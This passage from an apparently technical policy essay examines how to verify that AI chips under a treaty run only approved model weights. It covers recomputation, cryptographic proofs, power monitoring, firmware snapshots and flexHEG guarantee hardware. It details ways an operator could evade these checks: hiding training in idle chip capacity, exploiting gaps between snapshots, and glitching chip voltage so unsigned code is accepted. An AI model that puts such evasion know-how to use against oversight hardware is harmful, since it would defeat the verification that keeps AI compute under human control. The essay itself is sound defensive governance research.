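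Cankaya ran the same prompt ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products based on the A100, A40, H100, H200 and L40S. Every product reproduced its own results exactly. The H100 and H200 also matched each other, but results differed between chip generations. The verifier doesn't need the same hardware, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of the GPU. For parts of a model with 4 billion weights, the program's results exactly matched those from the A100, L40, L40S and H100 on up to 78 million numbers at a time.

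If a fraction p of the records is false, a random sample of k records includes at least one of them with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 average requests in a day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of imitating a GPU.

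The method has known gaps:

- Some kernels for compressed models use floating-point atomic operations, so their results vary from run to run. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model tested whose standard setup had this problem.
- On the H100, NVIDIA's library sometimes chooses undocumented kernels for texts shorter than 250 tokens. At 100 tokens, 38 percent of the numbers in one step differed from the prediction.
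- If the verifier simply repeats the calculation on another GPU model, it can still detect a different number format, but not a false batch size or a different division among GPUs. The differences between the two chips hide the effect.
- The imitation program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although several of them gave repeatable results on real GPUs.

Even an exact match is evidence only about the weights used in the calculation. In a mixture-of-experts model, an altered expert does not affect a sampled answer whose tokens never pass through it. The verifier would need either enough varied samples to reach every expert or a hash of the whole weight region.

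### Sampled cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could replace recomputation. The operator produces a short file showing that an answer follows from a committed set of weights, and the verifier can check it without having the weights. *Sable* (2026) describes such a system for exact inference. The verifier compares the weights' commitment before doing any heavy computation, so a proof made with other weights fails early.

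*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a scheme in which the operator proves only parts of a calculation, because proving all of it is slow. The operator divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass between them. The verifier then issues a random challenge that selects which chunks the operator must prove, in addition to the first and last, which it always proves. The commitment must come before the challenge, because an operator that could compute the selection itself would retry until the selection missed the false chunk.

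Their largest run used Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and a limit of eight tokens:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model, once per version | 5.4 hours |
| Running the model in the form the proof requires | 13.5 hours |
| Committing to 163 chunks and proving five | 21 minutes |
| Checking the proof | 46 seconds |

One answer therefore took about 13.9 hours, and the whole run took 19.3 hours. Three of the five proved chunks were chosen at random from 161, so a single false chunk would have had a 1.9 percent chance of being caught. Raising this to 95 percent would take 160 independent checks. An operator that swapped the whole model would probably falsify many chunks and be easier to catch.

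A bigger problem for a treaty is that the proof covers a version of the model that computes with integers. In Lim and Yong's test of a model with 1.1 billion weights, the integer version chose the same next token as the ordinary version only 85 percent of the time. They didn't measure agreement for the 70-billion-weight model. The proof is therefore not evidence about the answers a GPU gave users with ordinary arithmetic. Lim and Yong state these limits, though both work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol. For the H100s in a treaty, bit-exact recomputation looks much more practical today than this proof.

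### Work that produces no declared output

Recomputation and proofs can only check declared results, and secret training produces none. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* argues that if the verifier confirms enough records, the servers can't have had the time or spare computing power for anything else. In a similar approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

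A chip can be busy with inference and still have most of its arithmetic units idle, so counting hours isn't enough. To generate one token for each of ten conversations, an H100 reads 64 GB of weights, which takes about 21 milliseconds, and performs 6.4 × 10¹¹ operations. It could perform about 2.1 × 10¹³ in that time, so it uses only 3 percent of its capacity. Training an adapter takes roughly four operations per weight for each token, so the idle capacity could process up to 7,500 training tokens per second, although real software might reach only a third of that.

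Bit-exact recomputation can catch some of this work. If the operator puts training tokens into the same passes as users' requests, as FlexLLM does, the batch gets larger, which often changes the rounding of the declared answers. In Cankaya's tests, however, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Training that runs as a separate process doesn't affect the rounding, but it competes for memory bandwidth, so users' answers might arrive more slowly than they should.

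*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a method for detecting training in a separate process. The method compares the electric current a GPU draws with recordings of the declared work, and it needs no examples of cheating. The recordings must contain only the declared work, but an operator could run secret training while the verifier makes them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses energy consumption to estimate an upper limit on hidden work. In two measured examples, useful AI work used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times the theoretical minimum used elsewhere in the paper, so each unexplained joule could power only a fifth as many hidden operations as that minimum implies. The paper also finds that combining a power meter, the operator's declarations and recomputation achieves little unless the verifier has sensors on site.

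## Governance chips that would watch the weights

Locks, write logs and surprise hashes all need a component in the operator's building that the operator doesn't control. Since 2023, researchers have proposed using either new firmware for the AI chip or a separate processor dedicated to checking compliance with the agreed rules. Either would give a verifier a more trustworthy way to hash weights and sign the result. Detecting or blocking writes is harder, and whether the component can do it depends on where it sits in the machine.

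### Snapshots taken by firmware

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the firmware of AI chips save snapshots of the weights, so that governments can detect large training runs that break agreed rules. At occasional random moments, the firmware freezes the chip and sends a copy of the weights to the host CPU, and the operator stores it. The firmware also hashes the weights, using the chip's own cores for speed. It either keeps the hash in permanent memory that only firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash to the server, the chip stays frozen until the server acknowledges it, so the operator can't simply discard a hash it wants to hide.

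Later, inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check each chip's serial number, read out its hashes and look for signs of physical tampering. For each hash, the operator must provide the matching stored copy of the weights and a record of the data and settings that led to them. Shavit would count a refusal as a sign of guilt.

Most of this record-keeping is unnecessary for chips declared for inference, because the verifier can compare each hash with the approved one. But software usually splits large models across several chips, so each snapshot covers only part of the model. The verifier would then need either an approved hash for every part under every permitted split, or a Merkle tree with blocks small enough to fit any of the splits.

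Shavit's example assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. This is enough to catch training runs that occupy many chips for weeks. If an operator has 100,000 chips and secretly trains a model with 280 billion weights, inspectors who examine about 770 chips a year have a 90 percent chance of finding evidence of the run within 30 days of its end. Inference chips would need far more frequent snapshots. At this rate, if eight chips adjusted a model for an hour, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of a snapshot on any of them during that time.

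### Finding the weights in memory

The firmware has to hash the part of HBM that holds the weights, but different programs store their weights in different places. Shavit's lighter remedy is for the firmware to hash the regions that the operator claims hold the weights, and also save a copy of the compiled program running on the chip. An inspector can later match this program to its source code and work out where it stored the weights.

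The stricter remedy is to check the chip's code before it runs. A server that the verifier trusts confirms that the code keeps the weights in a specific region of memory, then signs the code. The firmware runs only code with this signature, much as an iPhone runs only apps that Apple has approved.

On an inference chip, requiring signed code could help prevent training as well as locate the weights, because the verifier could refuse to sign training code. The signature would have to cover the host program as well as the individual kernels. Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, and an inference library's ordinary kernels can perform many of them if the host starts them in a different order with different inputs.

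Firmware has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, a problem Shavit also leaves open. Until someone solves it, some chips would have to be exempt. If an agreement covered only the chips declared for inference, the operator could still train on chips declared for something else.

The operator might also delay installing the new firmware until shortly before an inspection. To prevent this, the chip would have to attest to its firmware version from the start. Even then, random snapshots would leave the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap open.

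### The parts of flexHEG

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The paper gives an overview of flexHEG, an idea that originated with the researcher David Dalrymple. A companion report by Petrie and Aarne, cited earlier for its estimate of encryption costs, covers the technical options in detail.

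The guarantee processor collects data from the AI chip, checks it against the agreed rules and signs the result. A GPU is too large and too secret for foreign experts to audit, so this processor would be small and its design public. It would have a random number generator, a reliable clock and enough permanent storage for months of logs. A verifier of weights could use the random numbers to time surprise hashes, the clock to date writes, and the storage to preserve the record through a power cut. For a chip that receives new experts every ten minutes, six months of the chained history described earlier would take up only about 1.6 MB.

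Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip. By the earlier estimate for the A100, one multiprocessor can hash at most about 4 GB per second, so hashing 64 GB would take at least 16 seconds. Hashing small random samples of blocks would therefore suit the guarantee processor better than hashing all 64 GB.

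The secure enclosure keeps the operator away from the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one reacts by itself. For example, sensors might measure the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in the wall, and if someone cuts the mesh, a circuit erases the signing key within milliseconds. The circuit could also destroy the chip, for instance with a voltage surge from a capacitor. An enclosure would make it harder to probe the HBM or disturb its voltage, which a write lock alone can't prevent.

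AI chips are awkward to seal because they produce up to 1,200 watts of heat and need repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. That is about one interruption for every five years of chip use, or 14 a year for an enclosure with 72 chips. Many of these could be handled without opening the enclosure, but some would require it. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rest can keep working after a failure.

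The interlock is a component that data passes through on its way to or from the AI chip. In the strongest design it is the only way in, so the guarantee processor can inspect everything that enters. The processor could hash weights as they arrive and use the hash to identify an approved model before the chip runs it. It could also encrypt the traffic between chips and withhold the keys from any chip outside a declared group, which would make it harder to pool the spare memory of many chips for a secret job. But when a kernel computes new weights and writes them over the old ones, nothing passes through an interlock at the edge of the chip.

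### Where it would have to sit to see a write

Petrie and Aarne consider several places to put the guarantee processor. They focus mainly on data access in general, but the processor's location would greatly affect what it could detect about writes.

| Place | Could it see writes to HBM? | Could it block them? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip, wired to the entrance of the L2 cache | Yes, all that pass through the cache | Yes | A new chip |
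| On the chip, as firmware for an existing control processor | Only those that the hardware reports to it | Only through page tables or existing locks | A signed update |
| In the HBM stacks | Yes, once the data leaves the cache | Too late, since kernels can already read the data in the cache | New memory |
| In the network card | Only those that the card makes itself | Only those that the card makes itself | A replacement card |
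| In a PCIe slot | No | No | An added device |

A processor on the chip receives only the signals that the designers route to it, so being on the chip isn't enough by itself to monitor the weights. According to Petrie and Aarne, each NVIDIA GPU reportedly has between 10 and 40 small control cores, and one of them, the GPU System Processor, can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. It is therefore well suited to computing hashes of the weights, but not to detecting writes that happen between hashes.

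Memory makers, including Samsung, are trying to put processors in or beside HBM stacks. Petrie and Aarne like this option because one design could work for many chips, since every leading AI chip uses HBM, and because the processor could take snapshots without relying on the GPU. A write log made this way would still have the drawbacks already described, with late records that each cover only part of the weights.

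Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network card if a project doesn't have the chip designer's help. Data centre owners can replace the card (Amazon already uses its own), and it can read HBM by DMA. But even a fast card carries only 100 GB per second, about 3 percent of the rate at which an H100 moves data to and from HBM. In NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, the chips exchange data over NVLink without using the card. An interlock in the card might detect training spread across many racks, but it would miss training within one rack, and certainly the training of an adapter on a single chip.

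A device in a PCIe slot or a replacement for the module that manages the server is even easier to add. Neither sits on the main data path, so both depend on DMA reads. The operator might fake these reads, and NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks them. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to relax this block anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers. The device would then get better snapshots, but it still could not see writes.

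### Declared updates in place of a write log

Petrie and Aarne describe taking snapshots at random times and keeping the hashes in secure hardware. The designs they work out in detail don't include write locks or hardware write logs. The closest feature to a write log is a log of declared operations, which they call a compute graph. Software reports each operation to the guarantee processor, such as "multiply block A by block B and store the result in block C". The guarantee processor then recomputes a small part of the result and compares it with the contents of memory.

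For a chip that only runs inference, the rule would simply forbid any declared operation from storing its result in the weight region after loading. This leaves the chip vulnerable to undeclared writes. Suppose the operator secretly changes block B and then declares an ordinary multiplication. If the guarantee processor reads the altered B from memory and recomputes with it, the results match. To detect the change, the processor would also have to check that B's hash is the same as after its last declared update, which brings back the problem of timing. Petrie and Aarne themselves warn that mistimed checks can create vulnerabilities.

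They estimate that a chip starts about 10 kernels a second and that each takes 1 KB to describe, so the log grows by 10 KB per second. Inference probably produces much more log data. We guess that each pass runs 500 kernels. At the 47 passes a second estimated earlier for a 64 GB model, the log would then grow by about 24 MB per second, or 2 TB a day. Most of these entries would repeat the same sequence and compress well. A log of only the writes to the weights would be far smaller, because there are hardly any in honest operation.

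flexHEG would be most useful to a verifier of weights if a manufacturer also added write detection at the entrance to the L2 cache. The guarantee processor could then hold the boundaries of the weight region, decide when to unlock it, and sign the record of writes. Without those circuits, it would have to infer from samples what they could report directly.

### Who approves firmware and rules

The lock or log is only as trustworthy as the parties who can change its code. On most devices, the manufacturer alone signs updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The processor hashes the update, checks every signature against a stored list, counts each party once, and installs the update if the count reaches k.

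A higher k makes the rules harder to weaken but urgent repairs easier to block. Weakening the rules takes k parties acting together, while any n − k + 1 parties can block a repair by refusing to sign. With five states and k = 4, four would have to conspire to remove the lock, but any two could block a security fix. In an agreement between two states that don't trust each other, k has to be 2, so either state can veto any change.

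Different changes can require different numbers of signatures. Approving another model for inference would mean adding a 32-byte hash to a list, and three signatures out of five might be enough. Changing the code that controls the lock could require all five. An update can also change who may sign or how many signatures are required, so the rules for such updates would need the most care.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* presented this kind of approval as a way to guarantee that chips enforce only restrictions that everyone has agreed on. But the guarantee processor's rules don't govern the GPU's firmware, which NVIDIA signs alone. If part of the lock runs in that firmware, NVIDIA could disable it without anyone else's signature. To prevent this, the GPU would also have to require several signatures for its firmware, or the guarantee processor would have to check the GPU's firmware version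 and stop the chip if it changed.

Operators also have to install the updates. If the chip only reports on its own use, updating can be voluntary, because each signed report shows which version of the rules applied. To force updates, the guarantee processor could require a new licence every three months, for example, and stop the AI chip if the licence expires or calls for newer rules than those installed. The licence is a small signed file that someone can carry in by hand, so the data centre needs no internet connection.

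Dalrymple's original plan went further by permanently limiting future rules, so that no later update could, for example, make chips report their users to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions because it would require nearly perfect firmware that no one could correct, and a precise definition of terms such as "backdoor". They also expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of chips and their locations.

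### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that redesigning all leading AI chips would take one to four years. After a new generation goes on sale, the old one remains useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The new chips would therefore displace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work, or between mid-2030 and autumn 2034 if they started in October 2026. This would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would stay competitive for longer.

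These numbers don't fit Petrie and Aarne's target of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Only changed firmware or added devices could come close to that date. Petrie and Aarne expected such designs to be deployed within two to four years if they were easy to integrate. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips. Both estimates are for designs that could take snapshots, but a write lock or log at the cache entrance would need the longer schedule.

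The research would cost little compared with AI data centres. Petrie and Aarne outline a project of $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. An essay published by IFP, a US think tank, recommends a three-year public programme of about $30 million to build a convincing prototype, which industry would then develop further. It argues that companies are unlikely to build the technology on their own because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. The only working flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 measured a chip's power use, which is not a direct measure of writes to memory.

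Petrie and colleagues saw two commercial reasons for manufacturers to build many of the parts anyway. Customers want to protect their models from theft, and US export rules could require secure hardware abroad. Both would lead to better encryption, attestation and seals. But a verifier needs the chip to stop its own user from changing weights, and neither reason gives manufacturers much incentive to build that.

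### Objections and replies

Anyone verifying weights has to depend on the chip's manufacturer. Devices that others can add, such as a network card, reduce this dependence for snapshots and network checks, but they can't watch the cache inside a GPU. Shavit points out that NVIDIA has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs, so manufacturers can restrict what a chip does. But the mining limit served NVIDIA's own plans, whereas a lock on weights would need pressure from governments.

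Both sides worry about hidden backdoors, which might let the state where the chips come from switch off the checks on its own chips or sabotage a rival's. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. To address this risk, they prefer a public design that experts from rival states develop together, justifying each choice. Inspectors could also take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design.

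If the states can't work together, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock down unless the outputs of the two matched. A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to falsify a report, but either bloc could stop the chip by making its processor disagree. Three processors with a majority vote would avoid this, if a third trusted supplier exists. Duplication only partly protects a write lock, because the two processors can check each other's decisions but would both rely on the same circuits at the entrance to the GPU's cache. The manufacturer would have to publish the design of those circuits and let inspectors confirm that the finished chips contain them.

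The objection with the weakest reply is that a state could tamper with the chips. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably break the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. Firmware is also vulnerable, because an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage exactly when it checks a signature may get it to accept unsigned code. That code could then leave the weights unlocked.

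They answer that one compromised chip doesn't matter much to an agreement about training, because to cheat, a state would have to tamper with many chips and hide the traces from inspectors. If it had altered 1 percent of its chips and every alteration left a visible trace, inspecting 300 random chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. This seems a good reply for large training runs, but it is much weaker for a small job on eight chips, which inspectors would probably never see.

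The cost looks manageable. Petrie and Aarne guess roughly that developers would ordinarily accept 1 to 2 percent in extra cost, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent if their leaders were committed to the project. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating the security parts might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 percent. A few comparators and a small record of writes would add very little. The enclosure, with its cooling and repairs, is likely to be the expensive part.

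Chips already in use are harder to deal with. In 2023, Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Old chips will probably matter less for training the largest models as new ones get faster. But adjusting an existing model takes far less computing power, so old chips would remain useful for it for many years. Seals and cameras could show that nobody had moved or opened them, but not what their kernels wrote to memory.

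### Cheating in secret and leaving openly

A covert adversary is an operator that violates the agreement only if it can still appear compliant. A write log in a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough to deter it. The operator can overwrite the weights or break the seal, but either act leaves evidence for the next report or inspection, and the operator can't be sure of removing it in time.

An overt adversary might expel the inspectors, stop sending reports and start training on every chip it has. Only a lock could slow such a state down, and only if breaking into the enclosure disabled the chip before anyone could remove the lock. The licence would also stop the chips when it expired, so a three-month licence would let them go on serving approved models for at most three months.

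This protection has gaps. The operator may have copies of the approved weights and can train them on chips outside the system. It could also train adapters on the locked chips until the licence ran out, unless the firmware allowed only approved kernels. Eventually, a state that can manufacture AI chips could make some without the restrictions.

States may also refuse to accept chips that others can disable. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that enforced rules might seem to violate a state's sovereignty, and that an agreement based on them could be less stable than one based on verification. They would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which would reduce the risk of sabotage. The other parties could still use the licence to stop the chips, by withholding approval.

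The alternative is to rely on early warning. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to estimate when states would prefer to stay in an agreement. Staying is worthwhile in their example if a state that leaves has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race that follows, if racing carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and if winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. Suppose that losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Leaving is then worth

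0.75 × (1 − 0.10) × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

times as much as staying, so a state with exactly these expectations would be roughly indifferent. Any delay in detecting a violation raises the 75 percent. A write log that the chips report every day would keep the delay short for secret training in the weight region, while snapshots every ten days could give the operator more than a week's head start.
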